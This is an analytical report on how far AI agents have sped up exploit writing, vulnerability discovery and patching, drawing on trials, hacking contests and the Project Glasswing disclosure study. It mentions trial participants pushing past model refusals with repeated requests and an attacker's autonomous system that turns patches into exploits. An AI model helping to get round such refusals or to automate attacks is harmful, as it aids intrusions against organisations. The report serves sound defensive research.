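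Meanwhile, AI is adding to the work of patching. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) argue in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that AI makes vulnerabilities cheaper to find and shifts the bottleneck to the people who review and release fixes. Mozilla, for example, fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026. Their argument is about software makers, but users then have to install the fixes. Poireault reports that Microsoft broke its own record for security updates in three monthly releases in a row. The extra work for users is smaller than the number of fixes suggests, because Microsoft bundles many Windows fixes into one update, though organisations may have more changes to test.

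Maintenance windows, the scheduled times when an organisation can take a system offline, also limit the benefit of faster testing. Suppose Larkfile's hospital installs updates on the third Monday of each month and needs eight days to test them. The patch came out on 10 March, so the hospital missed the 16 March window and had to wait until 20 April. An agent that cut testing to two days would have let the hospital install the patch on 16 March, three days before the first known attack. But if the patch had come out on 17 March, the hospital would have installed it on 20 April with or without the agent. Over many patches released throughout the month, the agent would save six days on average, but the hospital would still wait an average of about 15 days for a window.

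Factories have further reasons to delay patches. Moody's cites NIST guidance that updates to industrial control systems need extensive testing and can interrupt production. Other equipment, such as some medical devices, may need approval from its manufacturer or a regulator before the owner can change the software. An agent can prepare the test results, but somebody else has to accept them and take responsibility for the change.

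Qualys attributes some of the longest patch delays to forgotten servers and to equipment that staff set up without telling the IT department. An agent working from an incomplete inventory will miss these machines just as people do. Agents could search networks for them, but the organisation would still have to find out who owns each machine and whether it can safely be restarted.

A shortage of staff time seems to be the obstacle to patching that AI could reduce most. CyberScoop reports that Verizon's researchers think organisations often face more flaws than they have time to patch. The median organisation had 50% more known exploited flaws to patch than the year before. If agents took over the reading, sorting and routine testing, the same staff could patch more machines. To detect that gain, researchers would need to compare similar machines with and without agents, measuring time from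 the patch's release and counting the machines that remain unpatched.

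## What counts as AI uplift, and how to tell it from the older trend

To show that AI has made attacks or patching faster, researchers have to compare the same work done with and without AI. They call the difference uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes it as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access. Safety researchers mostly use the word for gains that might create or increase a risk, while researchers who study human performance use it for any measurable gain.

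Uplift is easiest to define for one stage of an attack. It is the difference between what an actor achieves with AI and what they would achieve without it, on the same task and to the same standard of success. The difference can be in time, cost or chance of success. If a criminal group would need 20 days to write an exploit that works on most Larkfile servers, and an AI agent cuts that to 2, the uplift is 18 days, or a factor of ten.

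The comparison is valid only if the conditions are the same with and without AI. If the agent's exploit works only on a single test server, the agent has done an easier task. The case without AI also has to include everything else the group could use. Once a researcher posts exploit code for Larkfile on 16 March, the group can download it, so an agent that writes another exploit saves them very little time.

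The standard of success matters because many AI-written exploits fail. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that defenders face a flood of "LLM-generated exploits that are claimed to work but don't." Measuring how quickly AI writes exploits without testing whether they work would therefore overstate the uplift.

### Capability, use and effect

People making claims about AI and attacks tend to conflate capability, use, and effect. Capability means an agent can do the task. Use means real attackers employ such agents. Effect means attacks come sooner, or reach more victims, than they otherwise would have.

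Attackers can use AI and gain nothing from it. In May 2026 Google reported that a criminal group had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a web-based administration tool, and planned to use it on a large scale. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group's own errors probably interfered with the attack, and the vendor has since patched the flaw. This is good evidence that attackers use AI, but not evidence of a faster successful attack.

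A real uplift in exploit writing may not produce a matching rise in break-ins, because attackers have other ways in. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which attackers got in through exploited vulnerabilities in 20% of breaches, abused credentials in 22% and phishing in 16%. A group that turns to exploits because they have become easier to write may stop buying stolen passwords.

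### Why a faster stage shortens the whole by less

Suppose an attacker needs 4 days to read an advisory and understand the flaw, 20 days to write an exploit and 6 days to launch the attack, or 30 days in all. An agent makes the writing ten times as fast. The total is now

4 + 20/10 + 6 = 12 days.

The tenfold speedup in writing the exploit has made the whole attack 2.5 times as fast. Launching is now the longest stage. Writing takes only 2 of the 12 days, so a second tenfold speedup in writing would save only 1.8 days. Even if an agent wrote the exploit instantly, the other work would still take 10 days.

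*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an essay published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that attackers were held back by the work of writing exploits. One of its examples is an attack on PaperCut, a print-management product. On 31 August 2026, a single operator set a few hundred agents to work on two flaws disclosed four days earlier, and the agents broke into a first victim within four hours. That speed fits the essay's argument, but the agents' work took up only about 4% of the time between disclosure and the first break-in. The rest had passed before the operator started, so agents twice as fast would have brought the attack forward by two hours at most.

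The same arithmetic applies to cost. Pesoli and colleagues model the cost of a confirmed vulnerability as the total cost of generating and checking candidate reports, divided by the number that turn out to be genuine. At invented prices of $10 to generate each report and $90 to check it, 1,000 reports cost $100,000. If 50 are genuine, each confirmed vulnerability costs $2,000. Cutting the price of generation to $1 per report lowers that to $1,820, a saving of 9%.

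Time-to-exploit can also miss uplift because it measures only the time to the first attack. Suppose a state group attacks a flaw on day 3 without AI, and agents cut the time that 20 criminal groups each need from 30 days to 12. Time-to-exploit is still 3 days, but on day 12 there are 21 groups attacking instead of one, and many organisations won't have installed the patch by then. A study of AI's effect therefore needs a count of attackers or victims at fixed times after disclosure as well as the date of the first attack.

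### The argument that agents closed the window

The common case for blaming AI runs as follows:

1. The time between disclosure and exploitation has shrunk.
2. AI agents have become able to write exploits.
3. Nothing else explains the fall.
4. Therefore agents caused it.

The claim that the time between disclosure and exploitation has shrunk is at least partly true. Censoring and late additions exaggerate the decline in the published data, but the number of flaws with an exploit at or before disclosure has grown.

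AI agents can write exploits, but they gained this ability after most of the fall in the Zero Day Clock's median. About 91% of that fall, measured in days, had occurred by 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Over 99% had occurred by 2023, and Mayoral-Vilches's timeline for AI agents dates their first exploitation of real, known vulnerabilities to April 2024.

This timing is weaker evidence against AI uplift than the 99% figure suggests. The median had only 5.3 days left to fall, so agents could not have cut it by many days, however good they were. Once it reached zero, it also became a poor measure of any later change. The series can rule out agents as the cause of the earlier fall, but it can't rule out an effect since then.

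The weakest premise is that nothing else explains the fall, because attackers had strong reasons to move early long before they had agents. In late May 2023, the extortion group Clop was exploiting a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer product, days before the product's maker released a patch. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes faster deployment of exploits as an existing trend among advanced attackers, and notes that Chinese state-linked spies have become good at sharing exploits among otherwise separate groups. A group that receives a finished exploit doesn't have to write one, so sharing can shorten the time to attack as much as an agent would.

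Attackers' targets also shifted toward enterprise technology, which accounted for 43 of the 90 zero-days that Google counted in 2025, a record share of 48%, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025*. Many of the affected products, such as firewalls and remote-access servers, face the internet, so an attacker can reach them without tricking anybody into opening a file. Google dates this "structural shift" to 2024, which makes it hard to separate from AI, since agents were improving in the same years. However, the yearly count of zero-days is weak evidence for the AI explanation, since it was 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

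So the argument doesn't explain the long decline in the time between disclosure and exploitation. These objections don't rule out the narrower claim that agents have sped up exploitation since about 2025, but that claim needs its own evidence.

### Google's case for a measurable change

In the best-known statement of the narrower claim, Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded in a September 2026 analysis that AI is measurably changing the pace of both vulnerability discovery and exploitation.

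The evidence is the rise in exploited vulnerabilities from about 11 a month to 18. Zero-days rose less, from 8 a month to 11 (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*). Most of the growth was therefore in n-days, where an agent that reads patches and advisories should help most. The increase was steepest among flaws Google rates as high risk. Attackers exploited 28 of these in 2025 and 75 in eight months of 2026 (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*), a fourfold rise in the monthly rate. If anything, these figures understate the growth, because attackers have had less time to exploit the flaws disclosed in 2026.

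None of these numbers shows whether an attacker used AI. Google says "it is possible" that attackers find it easier to turn public flaws into exploits with AI than to look for new flaws.

Growth in the number of disclosed flaws could account for much of the rise. According to Markovic, attackers exploited 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. The share in 2025 was nearly the same, about 0.21%, if disclosures that year ran at about the January 2026 level of 5,045 a month. Disclosures of high-risk flaws also grew, from 131 in January to 350 in August, but exploitation of those flaws rose fourfold. That makes the high-risk figures the hardest part of Google's evidence to explain by growth in disclosures alone.

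AI may also increase the supply of known flaws. An AI research agent found the BeyondTrust flaw that attackers were exploiting within four days of disclosure. Without the agent, the flaw might have stayed unknown for years. In that case, AI would have contributed to the attacks even if every attacker wrote the exploit by hand. The case does not prove that exploit writing has become faster, though, because a four-day interval was already ordinary in the Clock's data for 2023.

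By contrast, Christiaan Beek, who heads the intelligence division of the security company Rapid7, said that company boards confuse a real surge in AI-driven discovery with exploitation, "which hasn't materialized". For July to September 2026, Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, with an average of three days from disclosure to exploitation (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reporting the company followed.

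The 8% is a share of reports. An attacker who uses AI privately to write an exploit may leave no sign of it, so the figure is best treated as a minimum for AI use. Still, if most attacks that quarter were fast and few showed any trace of AI, speed alone is poor evidence that an agent was involved.

### Four ways to look for uplift

Counts of exploited flaws cannot settle the dispute because they do not compare attackers who use AI with attackers who lack it. Four research designs come closer, each suited to a different part of the claim.

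| Design | What researchers compare | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with people | Random groups with and without AI | Uplift for those people on those tasks | Results age quickly, and participants are not real attackers |
| Test of agents on known flaws | An agent's result with a fixed goal | Capability and its cost | Often no defenders, and no attacker choosing targets |
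| Natural experiment | Real attacks before and after AI access changes, alongside a comparison group | Effect | Depends on what would have happened otherwise |
| Forensic traces | Files and logs from real attacks with known signs of AI | Use | No record of the same attack without AI |

### Trials of people with and without AI

The research institute RAND ran the main randomised trial for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave hacking exercises to 157 people, half of whom had access to AI. The participants were novices and more technical people below the level of expert attackers. The exercises covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities,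 and formed three chains, each a complete attack. The AI models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Access to AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed a whole attack. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. The estimates were generally not statistically significant, so they could plausibly be due to chance.

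A statistically insignificant result is not evidence of zero uplift, especially in a trial this small. If each group had 40 novices and about 30% finished, the margin of error on the difference would be around 20 percentage points either way, so a real uplift of 18 points could easily look like chance.

Novices who finished an exercise did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences were not significant either. Comparing only the people who finished can also understate the gain from AI. If AI helps weaker participants finish, the AI group's finishers include more slow people, which lowers the group's average speed.

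Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift because AI seemed to give people the basic knowledge and motivation to continue, more than it helped them steadily at every step. Safeguards also slowed participants down. Half of those with AI met refusals, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-up requests. Attackers who run models without such safeguards would not lose that time, so the trial may understate how much AI helps them.

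Random assignment does not prevent every problem in trials like this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI tests in biology and chemistry, warns that people in the control group may use commercial AI tools after hours or get help from participants who have them. Suppose 60% of people succeed with AI and 30% without. If a third of the control group secretly uses AI, its success rate rises to 40%, and the measured uplift shrinks from 30 points to 20. The standard also notes that weak incentives can change the results. This is a particular concern here because a criminal expecting a ransom will persist longer than most volunteers.

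Hacking contests provide larger samples but weaker comparisons. NeuroGrid was a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges on the training platform Hack The Box. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* covers 958 human-only teams and 120 teams using AI agents under human oversight. Hack The Box reports that 73.3% of the AI-assisted teams completed a challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. But nobody assigned teams to the two groups at random, and a team able to connect an agent to the contest may have been better to begin with.

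The contest results also appear to contradict RAND's on who benefits. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones, whereas RAND's larger estimates were for novices. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Technical participants had less room to improve on RAND's easiest chain, while professional-grade challenges favor people who can tell when an agent is wrong. *Decompiling the Synergy* (EURECOM, 2025), a study of people working out what compiled programs do, fits both findings. With AI, novices understood code about as well as experts, but detecting vulnerabilities was the worst use of it because false alarms damaged trust and performance.

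Two smaller studies cannot supply the missing comparison. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) logged how volunteers worked with an AI assistant during a 24-hour contest and ran autonomous agents on the same challenges. Comparing the two can show what a person adds to an agent, but it can't reliably show what the agent adds to a person, because the volunteers chose to take part. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one novice with an AI agent for almost a year and compared the results on five challenges with those of 29 earlier contestants. A study of one person can't separate the agent's help from that person's talent or practice over the year.

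### Testing the agents themselves

RAND's result was outdated within months. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agent Claude Code, using the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models, solved every one of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when processes stalled. People using 2025 chatbots had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges.

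Strictly speaking, this is a test of capability, because no new group of people attempted the challenges with and without the agent. But the earlier trial provides a baseline for the same tasks, and the gap on the hard ones is far too large to be due to chance. The uplift on these exercises is clearly large for a beginner who can install the program. The exact speed is less certain, because in at least one case a model used progress left by a different model.

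It is harder to say how much of that uplift carries over to real attacks. Nobody was watching the target systems for intruders, and Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders. AI may be helping those defenders too. The experiment also provides little evidence about expert groups, who could already solve such challenges and who often carry out the first attack.

### Natural experiments

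To measure AI's effect on the time to exploitation, researchers need data on real attacks and an event that changed the AI help available to some attackers, or for some flaws, more than others. The release of a capable model might work, because it should matter most for flaws that are hard to exploit and very little for flaws whose exploit code was public from the day of disclosure.

Suppose the average time-to-exploit falls from 20 days before the release to 9 days after it for the hard flaws, and from 6 days to 4 for the flaws with public exploit code. Something other than exploit writing, perhaps better sensors, must explain the second fall. If the hard flaws would also have dropped by 2 days without AI, then AI accounts for the other 9 days of their 11-day fall. But if they would have dropped by the same proportion, a third, they would have reached 13.3 days without AI, and AI accounts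 for only 4.3 days. We can't tell from these figures which assumption is right, but several years of earlier figures would show whether the two groups usually changed by the same number of days or by the same proportion.

Real model releases have less clear starting dates because attackers adopt a model over months, rival models come out during that time, and an open model may give attackers a similar capability on a different date. Mosk's study of Project Glasswing has a clearer starting date, but it tests the effect of early access for defenders, not attackers.

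### Traces in real attacks

Investigators can sometimes establish directly that an attacker used AI. Google had high confidence that AI had helped with the criminal group's exploit in May, partly because the code contained an invented severity score and unusually detailed help text. These signs vary in strength. Suppose AI writes half of all attack scripts, and a tidy coding style appears in 90% of those and 30% of human-written ones. A tidy script then has only a 75% chance of being AI-written. An invented severity score is stronger evidence because a person has little reason to write one.

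The strongest evidence so far comes from Google and Mandiant, which in November 2026 described a multi-agent system they had found on an exposed server. The system took newly released patches for popular web applications, wrote exploits and ran them "without a human in the loop", Markovic reports. Comments in its settings described it as a pilot. The server also held data stolen from victims.

This shows that attackers have automated the step from patch to exploit, and it is stronger evidence against Rapid7's position than the monthly counts. It does not show how much time the operator gained. The server also held tools for guessing passwords, so some of the stolen data may have come from attacks that needed no new exploit. A dated log of each patch, exploit and break-in would show how quickly the system worked. Investigators could then compare that speed with the same operator's earlier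 attacks without AI, if they could identify them.

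## Finding vulnerabilities before attackers do

The multi-agent system that Google and Mandiant found on an exposed server starts from new patches, so it depends on someone having already found a flaw. AI can also speed up the search for flaws, for both attackers and defenders. A vendor that finds a flaw first can fix it before anyone attacks. But attackers can then learn from the patch and the CVE record about a flaw they might never have found themselves.

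The balance between zero-days prevented and n-days created depends partly on how many of the flaws the vendor finds are ones attackers would have found too. In a hypothetical example, a product has 1,000 undiscovered flaws, and attackers would find and use 10 of them in the coming year. The vendor finds 300 with AI, then patches and discloses them. If the two searches are unrelated, the 300 include about 3 of the attackers' 10, so the vendor prevents 3 zero-days. If attackers exploit 1% of the 300 after disclosure, they gain 3 n-days, and the number of exploited flaws is still 10. Customers are somewhat better off, because they can protect themselves against an n-day by installing the patch. If both sides use similar models that find the same flaws, however, the 300 might include 8 of the attackers' 10. If the vendor searches first, it then prevents 8 zero-days, while attackers still gain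 3 n-days.

### Who got the model and who did not

Project Glasswing gave some vendors that head start. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that twelve launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco and Anthropic itself, could use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own and open-source software. Many had already been using it for several weeks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name. IBM joined in May, and about 150 more organisations followed on 2 June.

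Companies controlled from China could never use the model, because Anthropic had barred them from all its models in September 2025. Mosk therefore compares 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. He assigns each published vulnerability to the firm whose product contains it, using the CVE records, the NVD and China's national database. The main comparison covers the six months before the launch and the six months after.

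### Comparing changes with changes

To separate the effect of Mythos from everything else that changed in April, Mosk uses difference-in-differences, which removes the change in the group without access from the change in the group with it. Glasswing firms disclose far more flaws than Chinese ones, so he compares proportional changes. In its simplest form the effect is

(*G* after ÷ *G* before) ÷ (*C* after ÷ *C* before),

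where *G* is the number of disclosures by Glasswing firms and *C* the number by Chinese firms.

The average Glasswing firm published 29 vulnerabilities a month before it had access and 116 afterwards, a fourfold rise. The Chinese total rose by a factor of 1.2, from 157 a month to 193. Dividing the first factor by the second gives 3.2.

Mosk's main estimate is lower, at 2.2, because it uses the logarithm of each firm's count and weights every firm equally. Microsoft and Google, whose counts rose sharply, dominate the simple totals. The table converts his estimates into percentages, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from his standard errors.

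| Comparison | Increase in disclosures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms, every firm weighted equally | 119% | 46% to 228% |
| Chinese firms, large firms weighted more | 211% | 75% to 454% |
| Chinese firms, with Claude Opus 4.6 counted separately | 63% | 3% to 158% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | 40% | −5% to 107% |
| Chinese firms, pretending the launch was a year earlier | −3% | −21% to 18% |

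The method works only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without Mythos. The pretended launch showed no effect, and the two groups did not diverge in the months before access, which supports this assumption. Mosk also looked for but did not find signs that China had tightened its disclosure rules in 2026, which would have made the Glasswing firms look better by comparison.

A harder problem is that the Chinese firms could use neither Mythos nor Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released to the public in February 2026. When Mosk counts the rise since February separately, the share due to Mythos drops to 63%. That may be too low, because the calculation attributes March's rise to Opus, although the launch partners were already using Mythos that month.

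The 26 non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Intel and Fortinet, could use public American models, so comparing with them comes closer to isolating what Mythos added. This comparison gives a smaller and less certain estimate of 40%. It ends in May because the June expansion may have included some of these firms. Oracle, for example, went from 28 vulnerabilities a month before the launch to 719 a month from June. Some of the 26 may also have been among the 40 unnamed organisations with access from April, which would make the effect look too small.

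In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security researcher Bruce Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and complains that Anthropic withholds the details. Mosk cites tests by the British and American governments in which Mythos did much better than public models at hacking tasks. Those tests are better evidence than Anthropic's announcements, though they measure performance on set exercises rather than in searching a large company's code.

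### What the extra disclosures were

The number of high-impact vulnerabilities, those whose potential damage is above the median, rose about two and a half times. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not increase, so the firms were not simply publishing a backlog of old reports.

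Some of the rise came from people without access to Mythos. At the average Glasswing firm, flaws credited to the firm's own teams rose from 4 a month to 32, which is the clearest sign that the model led to new finds. But reports from outsiders rose from 18 to 54, a larger absolute increase, and most of the extra reports came from researchers who had not been credited in 2024. These researchers may have been using public AI models to search the best-known American products. If so, part of the measured effect of access to Mythos is an effect of AI in general.

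Outside researchers who were already active in 2024 showed a different pattern. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than expected from researchers without that history, and about two and a half times as many as expected in other non-Chinese firms' code. Mosk interprets this as researchers moving to software whose vendors had no frontier model, which spread some of the benefit to those vendors. The change is small for each researcher, about one fewer Glasswing flaw every two years, and part of it may continue an earlier trend.

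### Whether repair kept up

Mosk used 658 flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative to test whether vendors fell behind. The programme passes researchers' finds to vendors and records the date of each report. Glasswing firms did not take longer to fix these flaws than other vendors, and the estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to ship fixes for Glasswing firms' flaws to their users.

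This is good news about the flaws that were made public. According to Mosk, however, the Zero Day Initiative publishes its advisory once a fix is out, so the data omit any report still waiting for a fix in October instead of counting it as slow. This censoring can hide a growing queue of unfixed reports, just as it hides late attacks in time-to-exploit figures.

There is probably a backlog of flaws that have been found but not yet patched. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, reported more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws found with about 50 partners, and described verifying, disclosing and patching them as the new bottleneck. Mosk's main estimate is about 470 additional disclosures a month for all 13 firms combined. The groups differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the flaws found had not yet led to public patches.

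### Why the exploited share fell by two thirds

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.42% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. That share fell by 0.92 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. The share also falls when firms publish more vulnerabilities, so the drop doesn't show that Mythos prevented two thirds of the attacks.

The 13 firms together published about 379 vulnerabilities a month before the launch, and 1.42% of them is between five and six exploited flaws a month. After the launch, the firms published about 1,500 a month. If attackers had kept exploiting the same number, the share would have dropped to about 0.36%, a fall of 1.06 points. The extra disclosures are therefore enough to produce the whole decline, even if no attacks were prevented.

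Mosk reaches the same view in his section on attackers, where he calls the decline in the share of flaws exploited "suggestive rather than established". When he compared the Glasswing firms with the 26 non-Chinese firms, he could use numbers as well as shares, and the number of exploited flaws did not change significantly. The Glasswing firms published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. Their total disclosures rose from about 343 a month to 675 a month in April and May, and that increase alone would lower the share exploited from 1.9% to 1.0%. The estimated fall is 1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about one point.

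The way flaws are found also affects the share that attackers were already exploiting when the flaws became public, which fell by about 70%. Many of these zero-days become public because somebody notices an attack. A model can find a flaw by reading code, without any attack, so adding thousands of such flaws lowers the zero-day share almost automatically.

If Mythos were finding vulnerabilities before attackers do, the number of zero-days would fall. It did not fall over six months, but that is too short a period to show whether Mythos affects the number. The Glasswing firms have about four zero-days a month, or 24 in six months. Preventing 30% of them would lower that count by about seven, and chance alone moves it by about five. Before the launch, attackers had also developed many of the zero-days they used that summer.

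The evidence is weakest on whether disclosures help attackers, because that question concerns n-days, the flaws first exploited after disclosure. Mosk writes that his counts rule out a doubling of attacks. This holds for all flaws exploited within two or three months, but not for n-days alone, where the 95% range runs from a fall of almost 80% to nearly a tripling. Only five Glasswing flaws from the launch period were first exploited after disclosure and within 90 days, too few to calculate a time-to-exploit. The number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, so attackers had more to work with.

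The comparison with Chinese products is weaker for attacks than for disclosures. In the main comparison period, catalogues recorded only eight flaws in Chinese products as exploited within three months, compared with 59 in the Glasswing firms' products. Evidence of attacks also appears later for Chinese products, at a median of 175 days after publication, while the median for Glasswing products is the day of publication.

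The results are also limited in scope. Because the Chinese firms had capable domestic models, Mosk measures the benefit of Mythos over weaker AI rather than over no AI. Anthropic chose large vendors whose software much of the economy runs on, whereas a company with two programmers might find as many flaws per line of code but be unable to fix them. Mosk also cannot see when users installed the patches, so the results do not show how soon customers were protected.

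### How many AI-found flaws attackers use

Counts of AI-found flaws outside Mosk's study are incomplete because CVE records have no standard label for them and, as Markovic notes, cloud providers often fix such flaws without requesting a CVE number. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck combined his own list of flaws found by Anthropic with a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative and counted 1,061 by mid-2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. Garrity compared this with the 1.4% rate for all vulnerabilities and concluded that AI-found flaws are no more likely to be exploited. Poireault (2026) repeats the comparison in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*.

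The two percentages measure different things. The 1.4% is the number of flaws newly listed as exploited in six months, many of them years old, divided by the roughly 35,000 CVEs published in that time. At most 347 of the 495 listed flaws could have been both published and exploited in the half-year, which gives 1.0% or less, and the true figure is probably nearer 0.6%. At 1.0%, we would expect about 11 exploited flaws among 1,061, so 14 could easily be chance, but at 0.6% we would expect only six, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for 14. If the AI-found flaws are mostly recent, attackers may prefer them.

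Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that half of the flaws Google considers likely AI discoveries let an attacker run programs remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Of the likely AI discoveries, 39% were low risk, compared with 69% of the others. More of them were medium risk, while flaws above medium risk made up about 3% of both groups. Google thinks the pattern largely reflects where researchers point their agents, and describes confirmed attacks on AI-found flaws as an early indicator rather than an established trend.

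Attackers have exploited a smaller share of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic found. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by 9 November, 442 CVEs had been credited to the company, about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers had exploited two of them.

### The work that falls on maintainers

Large vendors can pay people to check and fix what a model finds. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But open-source software often depends on a few maintainers, many of them volunteers, who review changes and publish new versions. Some maintainers asked Anthropic in the spring to slow its reports because they needed more time to design patches.

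Anthropic keeps a public ledger of its open-source finds, and VulnCheck has followed it through the autumn.

| Status in Anthropic's ledger | VulnCheck, September | VulnCheck, November |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

The 217 fixed findings are only 0.6% of the 37,966 total, but most findings had never reached anyone who could repair them. In September, only 9.8% had gone to a maintainer, so about 8% of the reported findings had been fixed. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) accepts part of VulnCheck's criticism but argues that Anthropic's figures do not support all of it, and adds that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. The ledger omits flaws that Microsoft or Cisco quietly patch in their own products.

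By 30 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, and 629 of them (12%) were confirmed as patched. The number of confirmed patches had been 217 four weeks earlier. This increase is unlikely to reflect the real pace of repair and may come partly from updating old records.

Checking is also a bottleneck for Anthropic. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company had over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in early October, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, explains that the company responded with OSS Scanner, a free service that sends reports without human review to projects that ask for them. Maintainers learn about real flaws sooner, but they also have to do the checking.

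How much work these reports create for maintainers depends on the share that hold up. Anthropic gives a true-positive rate of 94.2% for its findings, yet the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published OSS Scanner reports did not describe vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck. If each report takes two hours to check, a maintainer spends about four and a half hours per confirmed vulnerability at curl's acceptance rate, and just over two at 94.2%. curl is only one project, and a rejected report may still describe an ordinary bug worth fixing. Anthropic says that maintainers used to get "mostly slop" from AI models and now get high-quality reports, but better reports can still add up to more work if there are many more of them.

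### Attackers search too

On 11 May 2026, Google reported an exploit that a criminal group had built with AI. The group probably also used AI to find the flaw, which let them bypass two-factor authentication, the second check at login. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that Google had high confidence that AI was used in both steps, and that the model was not Google's own Gemini. It was the first zero-day exploit that Google believed attackers had developed with AI, and the company said its discovery "may have prevented" the planned attack.

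The case is evidence that attackers also use AI to find new flaws, but it is stronger evidence that they use it to write exploits. The signs of AI were in the exploit's code, and a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the exploit. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, thinks there are probably many more such cases. That is plausible, because outsiders learn about flaws attackers find only when somebody catches them being used, while flaws vendors find usually end up in a public record. Counting known cases on each side will therefore make defenders look further ahead than they are.

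State-backed groups are also searching for flaws. In the same report, Google described the North Korean group APT45 using AI to analyse vulnerabilities and check exploits on a scale that would be impractical by hand. It also described a suspected Chinese group, UNC2814, trying to get Gemini to research flaws in TP-Link's routers. Google did not confirm that either group found a new flaw and went on to use it.

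The defenders' head start may be short. Mosk cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the best Chinese models of mid-2026 performed about as well on hacking tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held for Mythos Preview, models of similar ability would have become available outside Anthropic's control between August and November 2026. Google counted 22 zero-days across all vendors in August, twice the year's monthly average, but one busy group of attackers or better detection could also explain a single month's rise.

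## From public information to a working exploit

Once a flaw is public, an attacker can use its CVE description, and often its patch, to write an exploit. Researchers can give an AI agent the same task in a laboratory and test whether the exploit works, so the evidence of AI uplift is more direct at this stage than at any other.

### How long people take

The usual human baseline is a median of 22 days from finding a flaw to having a fully working exploit. It comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart. The study examined more than 200 exploits that a private group held while the flaws they targeted were still secret. The flaws were in widely used software, and many were memory errors.

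An attacker who starts from a patch has a slightly different job. He must first work out what the patch fixes, but he knows that a flaw exists and roughly where it is. The RAND figure also covers only exploits that experts finished. It leaves out flaws they gave up on, so an expert would probably need longer than 22 days for a flaw picked at random, if it can be exploited at all.

### The first tests of agents

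Mayoral-Vilches recounts that in April 2024, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known flaws (87%) when researchers gave it the CVE descriptions, and one (7%) when they didn't. Vulnerability scanners and openly available models exploited none.

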